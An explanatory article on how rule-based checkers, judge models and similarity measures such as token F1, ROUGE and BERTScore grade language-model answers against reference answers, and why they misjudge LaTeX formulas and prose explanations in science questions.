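# Checking Long Scientific Answers Against Reference Answers: Why Matching Fails and What Has Been Proposed Instead

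## What does checking an answer against a reference involve?

Developers test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking them questions with known answers. Researchers call each known answer the reference answer or gold answer. The model writes a response, usually some reasoning followed by a final answer, and a verifier decides whether the response is correct. The verifier can be a program made of hand-written rules (a rule-based checker) or a second language model. People rarely check responses themselves, because one test may require thousands of verdicts and a training run far more.

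Checking an answer against a reference is fiddly even when the reference is a single number such as 71, and many questions a scientist would want to ask a model have answers that are nothing like a single number.

### One question in four steps

In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled Dr. SCI, a collection of about a million science questions for training models. In one physics question, an object falls onto a supermassive black hole and settles into the innermost stable orbit, and the task is to find the fraction ε of its rest energy (the energy equivalent of its mass) that it radiates away. The reference answer is ε ≃ 1/12.

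The verifier first has to extract the final answer from a response that may contain many other numbers. The Dr. SCI instructions tell the model to finish with a line that begins "The final answer is:" and to put the answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. The verifier then reads the contents of the box. If the model omits the box, a strict verifier fails the response, however good the physics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

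Next, the verifier cleans up the extracted answer. If the box holds `\epsilon \approx \frac{1}{12}` with a full stop after it, the verifier removes the full stop and any stray spaces, drops the variable name and the "approximately equal" sign, and turns the LaTeX fraction into 1/12. It cleans up the reference in the same way.

The third step is the comparison. The crudest method compares the two strings character by character, which works here only because the clean-up went well. Comparing a response of 0.0833 with 1/12 takes arithmetic. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four rule-based checkers, one of which tries an exact match, then a numerical match within one part in ten thousand, then symbolic algebra. The response 0.0833 is correct to three significant figures but off by four parts in ten thousand, so the numerical check rejects it, though it would accept 0.08333. The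 difference is too small to matter to a physicist, particularly as the question asks for an estimate. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark, uses a language model for its second round of grading and instructs it to allow about 2% on estimates, so even 0.083 would be marked correct.

The last step is the verdict, normally a 1 or a 0. The checker may also return no verdict because the program crashed or ran out of time. Xin tested the four checkers on correct answers rewritten in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning. The three-stage checker just described returned a verdict on 87.3% of them and accepted every one it judged. A test script that records a missing verdict as a 0 would count the other 12.7% as the model's errors, although the only fault is the checker's failure to read them.

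### Which kinds of answer have a mechanical test

The verifier checks whether two answers are equivalent, that is, whether they mean the same thing for the purposes of the question, even if they are written differently. How well a program can test this depends on the kind of answer.

An option letter is easy to check, since a program has to do little more than treat "B", "b" and "(B)" as the same answer. The options themselves have already narrowed the possible answers to one correct choice. For example, a question from GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, asks which energy difference would let a physicist clearly tell apart two short-lived quantum states. Any value well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts will do, but only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴, is that large. If the options were removed and 10⁻⁴ were kept as the reference, a program that checked for a match would reject 10⁻³, which is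 just as right. When the Dr. SCI team turned GPQA questions into open ones, they had to replace references like this with the condition that a correct answer must meet.

A checker can test whether two numbers are equal once they are in the same units and a tolerance has been set. It can also test formulas, at least in principle, because symbolic algebra software can often establish that two expressions are equivalent if it can parse them.

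Mechanical tests begin to fail when the answer is a short phrase. If the reference is "tidal forces", a response that names the differential gravitational pull from a companion star is correct, and one that names radiation pressure is wrong. Neither response shares a word with the reference, so matching words cannot distinguish them. A program could use a list of synonyms, but someone would have to write one for each question.

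When the answer is an explanation, it isn't clear what it would mean for a response to equal the reference. One Dr. SCI question asks about the ancestral traits of archosaurs, the group that contains crocodiles and birds, and how those traits set them apart from other reptiles. The reference is three sentences long, about 65 words, and mentions four-chambered hearts, air-filled bones, better respiration, lower body weight, and a possible later use of air sacs in flight and buoyancy. It doesn't specify which of these points a correct response must contain, so it's unclear whether a response that omits only buoyancy is correct.

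StudyBench divides answers more finely, into nine types, and has a separate judging rule for each. It compares the verdicts of these rules with those of a judge model, a general language model prompted to grade. The two agreed almost perfectly on option letters and true-or-false answers. The judge model accepted answers that the rules had rejected mostly when they were equations, intervals, numbers, ordered lists or short phrases. Dr. SCI divides its science questions into only two groups. A fixed procedure can check answers against the reference for 461,000 of them, while the other 545,000, more than half, are open-ended and have no such test.

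### What the verdicts are for

The older use of a verdict is in computing a benchmark score, the share of responses that the verifier accepts. Changing the verifier can change that score a great deal, even when the models have not improved. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran a public ranking that included 1,324 hard mathematics problems, and its checker looked for the answer inside one prescribed closing sentence. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that re-scoring all 3,751 models with a better checker raised the average score on these problems by 4.66 points. The scores of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek almost tripled, because they tend to put their answers in a box, a format the old checker could not read. The top 20 also changed substantially.

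The other use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to the same question, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training procedure makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. Much of RLVR's appeal is that it needs no human grader once the reference answers exist. Wrong verdicts matter more in training than in benchmarking because they affect what the model learns, not just its reported score.

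### Counting the mistakes

A verifier can make a false negative error, by rejecting a correct response, or a false positive error, by accepting an incorrect one. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, so each false positive lowers it. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, so false negatives lower it.

StudyBench supplies a worked case. Its rules grade each response first, and every response that they reject goes on to the judge model. Chen and colleagues counted the verdicts on 6,720 answers to olympiad questions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

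| | Judge model accepts | Judge model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 739 | 0 (assumed) |
| Rules reject | 1,753 | 4,228 |

If we treat the final result of both stages as the truth, 2,492 answers were correct and the rules accepted 739 of them, a recall of 29.65%. Their precision is 1 only by assumption, because the judge model did not check the answers they accepted. The judge model may also have wrongly accepted some of the 1,753 answers that the rules rejected, in which case the rules' true recall is higher than 29.65%.

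Raw agreement between the two graders is 73.9%, which sounds respectable. But both reject most of what they see, and two graders who mostly reject will agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the rules accept 11% of answers and the judge model accepts 37%, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 60% of answers (0.11 × 0.37 for joint acceptances plus 0.89 × 0.63 for joint rejections). Kappa is about 0.35. Researchers also use kappa to compare a verifier with human experts, which is the most important comparison and the most expensive.

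The lopsided pattern in the table is typical of rule-based checkers. In the measurements that Gupta and Joshi collected, such checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions, recall was between 0.35 and 0.58. An answer that a rule-based checker accepts is nearly always correct, but its rejections are much less reliable, especially outside mathematics.

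### How a verifier can reverse a ranking

One might hope that a strict verifier at least treats everyone alike, so that scores come out too low but in the right order. This holds only if its error rates are the same for every model. Let p be a model's true accuracy, r the verifier's recall on that model's responses, and f the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. Of the correct responses a share r gets through, and of the incorrect ones a share f, which gives

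measured score = p·r + (1 − p)·f

A checker that never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0) can still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time, but the checker accepts only half of its correct answers because of how they are written (r = 0.5). Model B is right 50% of the time and writes more conventionally, so the checker accepts 80% of its correct answers (r = 0.8). Model A scores 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 and model B scores 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40, which puts the weaker model ten points ahead. DeepSeek's models were in much the same position as model A on the old Hugging Face ranking.

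When f is above zero, the measured score can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge model with r = 0.9 and f = 0.3. This judge scores a model too high if its true accuracy is below 0.75 and too low if it is above 0.75. Measured differences between models therefore shrink, even when the judge treats all of them the same.

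*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two judge models ranked two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in the wrong order. The judges graded the models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when grading Gemma. For one judge, recall minus the false-positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, while random guessing would give 0.

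If r and f are known, the true accuracy can be calculated as p = (measured score − f) / (r − f). Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the two invented models, it gives 0.60 and 0.50. But somebody has to grade a sample of responses by hand to find r and f. In one of the settings that Lee and colleagues calculate, estimating the true accuracy to a range of ten points takes about 200 hand-graded responses. When Fiedler reused one model's rates for another on the biology questions, the estimates got worse, with Gemma now 33 and 22 points behind.

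### How long reference answers are

"Long answer" could mean anything from a sentence to an essay, and reference answers vary in length even within one dataset. In *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 2.8 million questions from web documents, with a reference answer where the document allowed one. About 82% of the questions have a reference. Of all the questions, 10.7% have a one-word reference, 20.0% have one of two to nine words, and 50.9% have one of ten words or more. Roughly five in eight of the references are therefore at least ten words long.

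Reference answers can vary widely in length. In one release of RaR-Science, a set of science questions with grading criteria, the shortest reference is a single character and the longest is about 9,600 characters, or roughly three printed pages. Some of the long ones are full worked solutions with the actual answer somewhere inside.

Dr. SCI draws on both of these collections, among others, but very long references appear to be much rarer in it. Its references average 30.1 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and only 0.3% exceed 250. That average covers both the open-ended questions and 461,000 questions whose references are numbers, formulas or letters. Even if each of those 461,000 references were only one token long, the open-ended references would average at most about 55 tokens, or two or three sentences. In practice, a "long" reference answer is usually between a phrase and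 a paragraph, and the archosaur answer is on the long side.

However, these figures describe the data after extensive cleaning. Before measuring anything in Dr. SCI, Chen and colleagues removed questions with empty or malformed references, reduced the checkable references to the shortest adequate form, and removed all open-ended mathematics, most of which asks for proofs. In the source collections, they had found many references that were long, unprocessed natural-language text, and some in which a box meant for a final answer enclosed a block of text and symbols. Anyone who works from the raw collections should expect more of both than the 0.3% figure indicates.

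## Why do rule-based checkers reject correct LaTeX answers?

Suppose the reference answer is 3√3/4, written in LaTeX as `\frac{3\sqrt{3}}{4}`, and a response ends with `\boxed{\dfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{3}}`. The two are equal, but a rule-based checker has to establish this in stages, and it can wrongly reject the response at any of them.

Math-Verify, which Hugging Face used to re-score its public ranking, is a typical rule-based checker. According to its README, *Math Verify*, it extracts the answer from the response, converts it to a form that SymPy can work with, and compares it with the reference. SymPy, a free Python library for symbolic algebra, can rearrange and simplify formulas without putting in numbers. In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) describe the steps of a similar checker in more detail. They wrote it for the competition problems in MATH.

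### From the box to the verdict

The checker of Dhanakshirur and colleagues takes the last `\boxed{}` in the response and counts braces to find where it closes, because the answer may contain braces of its own. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) warns that a search pattern written for a fixed depth of nesting silently returns nothing on an answer like `\frac{3\sqrt{3}}{4}`. Other extraction bugs lose only part of the answer. For example, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that dropped the exponent from `\boxed{a^2}`.

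Math-Verify can also fail to find an answer when a model writes LaTeX without the dollar signs that normally mark it as mathematics. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) describes a workaround: add the dollar signs and try again.

If the answer is not boxed, a checker risks either missing correct answers or accepting accidental matches. The grader in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, looks for a line labelled as the answer, then the last equation, then the last number. Dhanakshirur and colleagues don't fall back on the last number, because a digit somewhere in the reasoning may happen to equal the reference. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), a grading rule for biology questions reads the first number instead, and it rejects one correct answer only because that number is not the one the question asks for.

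The checker then cleans up the answer by standardising commands that mean the same thing, such as `\frac` and `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction. Dhanakshirur and colleagues clean each answer under two sets of conventions and accept a match under either. They also remove units, currency signs and the commas in large numbers. Removing units is reasonable for competition mathematics but dangerous in science, where 5 metres and 5 kilometres would both become 5. *MedPhysBench* converts units instead, and it treats the gray and the sievert as units of different quantities. Both are joules per kilogram, but the gray measures absorbed radiation, while the sievert weights it by the harm it does to the body.

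Clean-up rules never cover every way of writing the same answer. *TinyV* (2025) sorts correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected, and its examples include `f(x)=2x` against `f(x) = 2 x`, and an interval ending in ∞ where the reference had +∞. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the reference was `\frac{1}{4}`. The settings may have caused that rejection, since in Xin's audit Math-Verify accepted the same kind of change when set to read LaTeX and rejected it when set to read plain expressions.

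In the opening example, clean-up removes the `\dfrac`, but the two strings still differ, so the checker compares their numerical values. Both evaluate to 1.2990381, so they agree well within the 10⁻⁶ tolerance that Dhanakshirur and colleagues allow, and the checker accepts the answer.

Tolerances cause the opposite error, making a checker accept wrong answers. The three-stage checker in Xin's audit accepts any answer within one part in ten thousand of the reference. The allowed error is 0.1 for a reference of 1,000, so 1,001 fails, but it grows to 1 for a reference of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker accepted none where the reference was below 10,000 and all 206 where it was 10,000 or more, while the other three checkers rejected all 1,287. Being off by one hardly matters for a measured quantity of this size, but it makes the answer wrong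 if the question asks how many graphs or molecules satisfy some condition.

A fixed tolerance also fails for very small quantities, which are common in physics. If a checker accepts any difference smaller than 10⁻⁶, it accepts 3 × 10⁻⁷ when the correct answer is 10⁻⁷, even though that is three times too large. *MedPhysBench* avoids both problems by giving each question its own range of acceptable values.

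Comparing formulas with variables usually requires algebra. If the reference is `\frac{1}{2}mv^2` and the response is `\frac{mv^2}{2}`, the checker translates both into SymPy expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the result is zero, the formulas are equal. The translation is difficult because LaTeX describes how a formula looks without specifying much of its meaning. `f(x+1)` could be a function applied to x + 1 or a variable f multiplied by it. *HARDMath2* (2025), an applied mathematics benchmark that students wrote for a graduate class, required every question to define its variables and had to add support for special functions such as the gamma function.

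Even after a successful translation, SymPy's built-in equality check may fail to match equivalent formulas, as it did for *HARDMath2* problems where different methods give different forms of the same answer. The benchmark's checker therefore gives every variable a random value between one and two and compares the resulting numbers. Two unrelated formulas are very unlikely to agree at a random point. However, the test can't distinguish formulas that differ only outside that range, such as x and |x|.

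Simplifying a messy expression can also take a very long time, so Dhanakshirur and colleagues stop each attempt after five seconds. Correct answers that take longer to simplify get no credit.

### When the LaTeX itself is damaged

Answers also often contain invalid LaTeX, and the simplest fault is a missing brace. If a response ends after `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}`, a checker that counts braces reaches the end of the text without finding the brace that closes `\boxed{`. If the missing brace is in the reference, the parser usually fails.

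Scanning also causes some rejections. Software that converts page images into text sometimes puts spaces between the letters of a function name, so the sine function becomes `\mathrm{s i n}`. An algebra parser may parse this as the product of three variables. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) includes a clean-up rule that turns such strings back into `\sin`, `\cos`, `\log` and about a dozen other function names.

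Backslashes in LaTeX can be misread when an answer is stored in JSON, a text format many developers use for datasets and model outputs. In JSON, a backslash and the letter after it can stand for a special character, such as `\n` for a line break, `\t` for a tab, and `\f` for a form feed, which once told printers to start a new page. To store `\frac` properly, a program has to write two backslashes. If it writes only one, the next program to open the file reads `\f` as a form feed, which most screens don't show, followed by `rac`. Similarly, `\theta` becomes a tab followed by `heta`, and `\beta` becomes a backspace followed by `eta`. These errors produce no warning because JSON permits all of these codes. It doesn't permit `\s` or `\p`, so a single-backslash `\sqrt` or `\pi` makes the file unreadable, and the error is easier to notice.

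Small models have a lot of trouble writing LaTeX inside JSON. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had to put its answers to MATH problems into JSON, only 47.4% of its outputs were valid JSON and only 8.5% were counted as correct. An automatic prompt optimiser then got the model to leave LaTeX out of its answers, and validity rose to 77.9% and accuracy to 39.0%. The paper's example of an illegal escape sequence is the `\t` in `\times`, but JSON accepts `\t` as a tab. Some of the outputs counted as valid may therefore have contained corrupted formulas.

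A silent fault of this kind probably occurred at Kagi, a search company that also offers AI models. A user's bug report, *latex commands starting with the letter n do not render correctly*, describes LaTeX commands that appeared on screen without their initial n, and suggests that the software was treating `\n` as a line break. This was a display fault in a product, and it is unclear how often it has also reached a benchmark's reference answers. Some developers guard against it. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes page images, includes a rule that formulas must still be valid LaTeX after a program reads them back from JSON.

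A damaged response affects one model's score, but a damaged reference can make the checker reject every model's correct answer to that question. Suppose the `\f` in a reference of `\frac{3}{4}` has been turned into a form feed. The checker strips the form feed as white space, leaving `rac{3}{4}`, which doesn't match a correct response of `\frac{3}{4}`. The numerical test also fails, because the response equals 0.75 and the reference has no numerical value. The algebra parser may fail to read the reference, or may read it as the variables r, a and c multiplied by 3 and by 4, and 3/4 − 12·r·a·c is not zero. Responses of 0.75 or 6/8 fail too. If a share d of a benchmark's references are damaged like this, and those questions are no harder than the others, a model with true accuracy p can score only p(1 − d), even if the checker makes no other mistakes.

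Comparing each reference with itself won't expose a corrupted one such as `rac{3}{4}` if the checker begins by comparing strings, because the two strings are identical. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports a check of this sort on 201 reference answers and 47 rewritten forms, in which the checker accepted 247 of the 248. For 155 of the problems, the only form tested was the reference itself. The single failure was a rewritten form, `90 - (25)/(2)\pi`, checked against `90 - \frac{25}{2}\pi`.

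Testing a checker on its own reference answers reveals more if the checker has to parse them. Xin cites a Hugging Face guide in which a standard test program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, which the guide attributes to LaTeX parsing. For the remaining 6%, even a response that copied the reference exactly would fail. The Skywork developers also found that Math-Verify sometimes altered a correct reference when they passed it in directly, and they called putting it inside a `\boxed{}` first "a crucial step".

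### Complicated formulas

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrincipiaBench, a benchmark in which every answer is an equation, an inequality, an interval, a set, a matrix or a piecewise function (one with different formulas on different ranges). The paper describes three correct answers that SymPy-based checking failed to recognise as correct.

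One is a probability density. The reference is

f(u, v) = (1/2π) · 1/(1 + v²) · e^(−u/2), for u > 0 and real v,

and the response puts everything under one fraction bar, with v² + 1 in place of 1 + v². Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to the reordered terms and the different way of writing −u/2. That is probably not the whole explanation, since SymPy sorts the terms of sums and products automatically and treats 1 + v² and v² + 1 as the same expression. The parsing looks like a more likely culprit. The formula comes with a function name, an equals sign and conditions on u and v, and the response also has the word "for" in the middle.

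In another case, the reference is `-4n\mathrm{i}` and the response is `-4in`. The command `\mathrm` only sets the i upright, which is how many physicists and engineers write the imaginary unit. If the parser reads one i as the imaginary unit and the other as an ordinary variable, SymPy will treat the two answers as different.

The remaining case involves an infinite product. The reference begins with the words "The generating function is" and indexes the product by n ≥ 1, while the response gives only the formula and uses the index m, running from 1 to infinity. To accept the response, a checker would have to ignore the English words, recognise that the two ranges are the same, and know that renaming the index doesn't change the value.

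Aggarwal and colleagues then compared Math-Verify with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that they prompted to judge whether two answers were equivalent. They sampled 200 answers from two open models, 100 that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Eight people labelled the answers, two to each, and the team kept the 168 on which both labellers agreed. o3 was right on 158 of these (94.05%), and Math-Verify was right on the other 10.

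These figures leave out every answer on which the two verifiers agreed, which may be the great majority, including any that both misjudged. They therefore don't give an overall error rate for either verifier. The equal split between the two kinds of disagreement also came from the sampling, so it doesn't show which kind is more common.

The labellers judged 93 of the 168 answers not equivalent to the reference. o3 wrongly accepted at most 10 of those, so Math-Verify must have wrongly accepted at least 83. The rule of thumb that one can trust a rule-based checker when it accepts an answer comes mostly from short mathematical answers, and it may not hold for matrices and piecewise functions.

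### An audit of four checkers

Xin's audit measures wrong rejections without human labels. It rewrites a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any checker that rejects the new form is certainly wrong. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that do change the meaning, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. The table covers the meaning-preserving rewrites that each checker is claimed to handle.

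| Checker | Equivalent forms accepted | Forms with a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-stage checker | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

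The string clean-up has the top score although it does no algebra, but that score is a little misleading. Xin doesn't count failures on forms outside a checker's stated scope, and the string clean-up's scope doesn't include sets or unreduced fractions such as 12/36 for 1/3. It rejected all 2,696 rewrites of those two kinds. If we count them, its acceptance rate falls to about 87%, the same level as the three-stage checker. Counting out-of-scope forms also puts the plain-expression setting of Math-Verify at about 42%.

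In its default setting, which reads LaTeX, Math-Verify accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop or a line break. Errors of this kind account for 93.0% of its failures. Fixing only the handling of whitespace and punctuation would raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%.

Verdicts also depend on a checker's settings. The two configurations of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so readers can't tell how a paper graded its answers from the name Math-Verify alone. The method can also vary between computers. TorchRL, a training library from PyTorch, compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise just compares the strings after removing spaces.

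The three-stage checker failed on equivalent forms only by returning no verdict on answers it couldn't parse, including every unreduced fraction and every set. The string clean-up failed only by rejecting correct answers. The first checker therefore needs a better parser, while the second needs better comparison rules. Answers with no verdict can also go to a second verifier, but nobody knows which rejected answers to send. If crashes counted as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

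This distinction is less clear for Math-Verify. It returned a verdict on every form in the audit, but it sometimes extracts nothing from an answer and then presumably rejects it.

### Trivial clean-up or hard algebra?

Xin concludes that the problem is mostly "string hygiene, not grammar", and that much of it is easy to fix. Other results support this. The checker in *Sample More, Reflect Less* does some routine clean-up and counts braces correctly. When its developers made six cosmetic changes to each of 1,819 reference answers, such as adding a final full stop or an extra pair of braces, it accepted every altered answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) get Math-Verify to accept more answers by giving it several versions of each one, with and without dollar signs and before and after clean-up, and counting the answer as correct if any pair matches.

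But these tests could hardly have found anything else, because a rewrite that is certain to preserve meaning is usually a mechanical change to the text, such as an extra space or a different fraction command. Such changes don't reproduce the structurally different formulas that models reach when they solve a problem by another method, which *HARDMath2* had to handle. The reference answers were also short. Xin took them from school and competition mathematics and added 2,000 synthetic ones, partly because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real answers. PrincipiaBench contains many sets and intervals. Xin treats the audit's error rates as a lower bound and cites a false-negative rate of about 38% on real model responses.

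Both accounts are probably right about different kinds of answers. For a number or a short expression, most wrong rejections come from clean-up errors that are easy to fix. For longer formulas, even after the full stops are fixed, the checker must still handle sentences around the formula, undeclared conventions like the upright i, and sometimes a real algebra problem. The PrincipiaBench cases suggest that reading the notation is often a bigger obstacle than the algebra. Scientific answers are more often longer formulas, which is consistent with the much lower recall of rule-based checkers on general science questions.

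### Partial credit for nearly correct formulas

All of these checkers return a 1 or a 0, so a page of correct physics that ends with a missing factor of two scores the same as nonsense. PHYBench, a benchmark of physics problems from 2025, introduced a graded score called Expression Edit Distance (EED). It uses SymPy to simplify the reference and the response and then writes each as a tree. The tree for ½mv² has six nodes: a multiplication, with ½, m and a power beneath it, and v and 2 beneath the power. The edit distance is the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and replacements of nodes that turns one tree into the other. Dividing it by the size of the reference tree gives a relative distance r:

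r = edit distance / number of nodes in the reference tree

- score = 100 if r = 0
- score = 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- score = 0 if r is 0.6 or more

If the response is mv², the trees differ by one deletion, so r = 1/6 and the score is about 43. Because scores jump from 60 to 100, a nearly correct formula always scores well below a correct one.

EED measures how similar two formulas look, which is only loosely related to how good the physics is. A response of ½mv³ also gets 43, although it doesn't have the units of energy. The score depends on the length of the reference too, so the same error in a tree of 30 nodes would score 57. A small mistake early in a derivation can change the final formula so much that it scores zero.

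EED also has the weaknesses of the checkers it is meant to improve on. If SymPy fails to simplify two equal formulas to the same tree, a correct response loses at least 40 points. If the LaTeX doesn't parse, there is no tree to compare.

*CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark in condensed matter physics, criticises EED for handling equations poorly and proposes a successor, SEED. For an equation, SEED typically subtracts one side from the other and scores the resulting expression. It compares lists item by item and checks whether each end of an interval is open or closed. It also standardises more of the LaTeX than EED does before parsing, including script fonts, vectors and derivatives, and deletes `\text{}` commands because they cause parsing errors.

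## Why does matching fail when the reference is prose?

A program can often check whether two formulas are equal by subtracting one from the other, but no comparable test exists for sentences. When the reference is prose, traditional methods measure how much the response resembles it, either by counting shared words or by comparing numbers that a language model computes from the two texts. This resemblance is often a poor measure of whether a scientific explanation is correct.

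### Four ways to measure resemblance

The simplest method is exact match, which compares cleaned-up strings and is the first step in many rule-based checkers. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *SQuAD* (2016) did much to popularize both. It is a reading test of more than 100,000 questions in which each answer is a short stretch of the accompanying passage. Its versions of both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

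Token F1 treats the response and the reference as two bags of words, with no order. It combines precision and recall, which here count words instead of verdicts. Precision is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the reference)

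Exact match penalizes acceptable answers even when they are this short. One person's answers to SQuAD questions scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 against other people's answers. Most mismatches came from inessential words. For example, one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another wrote "movement of the monsoon trough", which gives an exact match of 0 and, ignoring "the", an F1 of 0.67 (4/6).

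ROUGE comes from research on automatic summaries. *ROUGE* (2004) describes a set of measures that count the overlap between a computer's summary and summaries that people wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the basic form, which divides the overlap by the total for the reference and so measures recall. Many papers report an F1 version instead.

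Embedding methods are meant to compare texts by meaning rather than exact wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word or a text, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Programs usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, drawn as arrows, point in the same direction. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a word-by-word version for judging machine translations and image captions. It computes an embedding for every word in its context, pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the response, and averages the similarities to get a recall. Pairing each word of the response with the most similar word of the reference gives a precision, and the two combine into an F1. A simpler method computes one embedding for each whole text and takes the cosine between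 them. Most models for this build on work by Reimers and Gurevych (2019).

Except for exact match, these methods produce a score, but a verifier has to accept or reject each response. The usual solution is to choose a threshold and accept every response whose score reaches it, as *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) does with BERTScore.

Researchers still use these measures on science questions. The organisers of a contest on scientific question answering used ROUGE and BERTScore as their main measures, according to one team's paper, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026). *FindLink* (2026), which is about judging connections between scientific findings, reports both along with scores from a judge model and human reviewers. Its BERTScore covers only the first 512 tokens of an answer, so any text after that doesn't affect the score.

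### A worked example

Suppose the question is why a catalyst speeds up a reaction, and the reference is "The reaction rate increases because the catalyst lowers the activation energy". That is 11 words, counting every "the". The table scores three responses:

| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reaction rate increases because the catalyst raises the activation energy | No | 0 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
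| The activation energy increases because the catalyst lowers the reaction rate | No | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| A smaller energy barrier lets more collisions succeed, so it runs faster | Yes | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Changing "lowers" to "raises" leaves 10 of the 11 words in common, so F1 is 20/22, or 0.91. The correct paraphrase has 12 words and shares only "energy" with the reference, so its F1 is 2/23, or 0.09. Ignoring articles, as SQuAD does, changes these scores only to 0.88 and 0.11.

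The middle response gets the chemistry backwards, but it has a perfect F1 because it uses exactly the same words as the reference. Its ROUGE-L score, which also depends on word order, is 0.64, still seven times that of the correct answer.

For every one of these measures, a threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept both wrong answers. Exact match rejects all of the answers, including the paraphrase.

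An embedding method would probably give the paraphrase a much better score, since "energy barrier" and "activation energy" are close in meaning, but it would probably score the wrong answers highly too. "Raises" and "lowers" appear in similar sentences, so language models tend to give them similar embeddings, and the other ten words match almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found BERTScore more robust than older measures on a test of deceptive paraphrases, so it is somewhat sensitive to changes like these. But a grader needs the wrong answers to score below the right one, and being more robust than ROUGE doesn't guarantee that.

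### What resemblance leaves out

The catalyst sentence makes a single claim. Real reference answers are longer, and length adds problems of its own.

Scientists can state any fact in many ways, and the reference usually contains only one of them. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark on turning research papers into policy briefs, found that small changes in grammar or wording sharply lowered ROUGE scores even though the meaning stayed the same.

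The reverse problem is that a response can be wrong because of a single word and still score highly. Token F1 gives every word equal weight, so replacing one word in an otherwise identical response lowers the score by one word's share of the total, however important the word is. That share is 0.09 for the 11-word catalyst reference. For the 65-word answer about archosaurs from the Dr. SCI collection, changing "lower body weight" to "higher body weight" would lower the score by less than 0.02.

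A response can use the same words and numbers as the reference but assign the numbers to the wrong things. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for methods of grading long answers. One of its exam questions asks for the types of white blood cell and their percentages, and the reference gives neutrophils as 50–70% and lymphocytes as 20–40%. A response that swaps those two ranges and copies everything else still has a token F1 of 1, because token F1 ignores word order.

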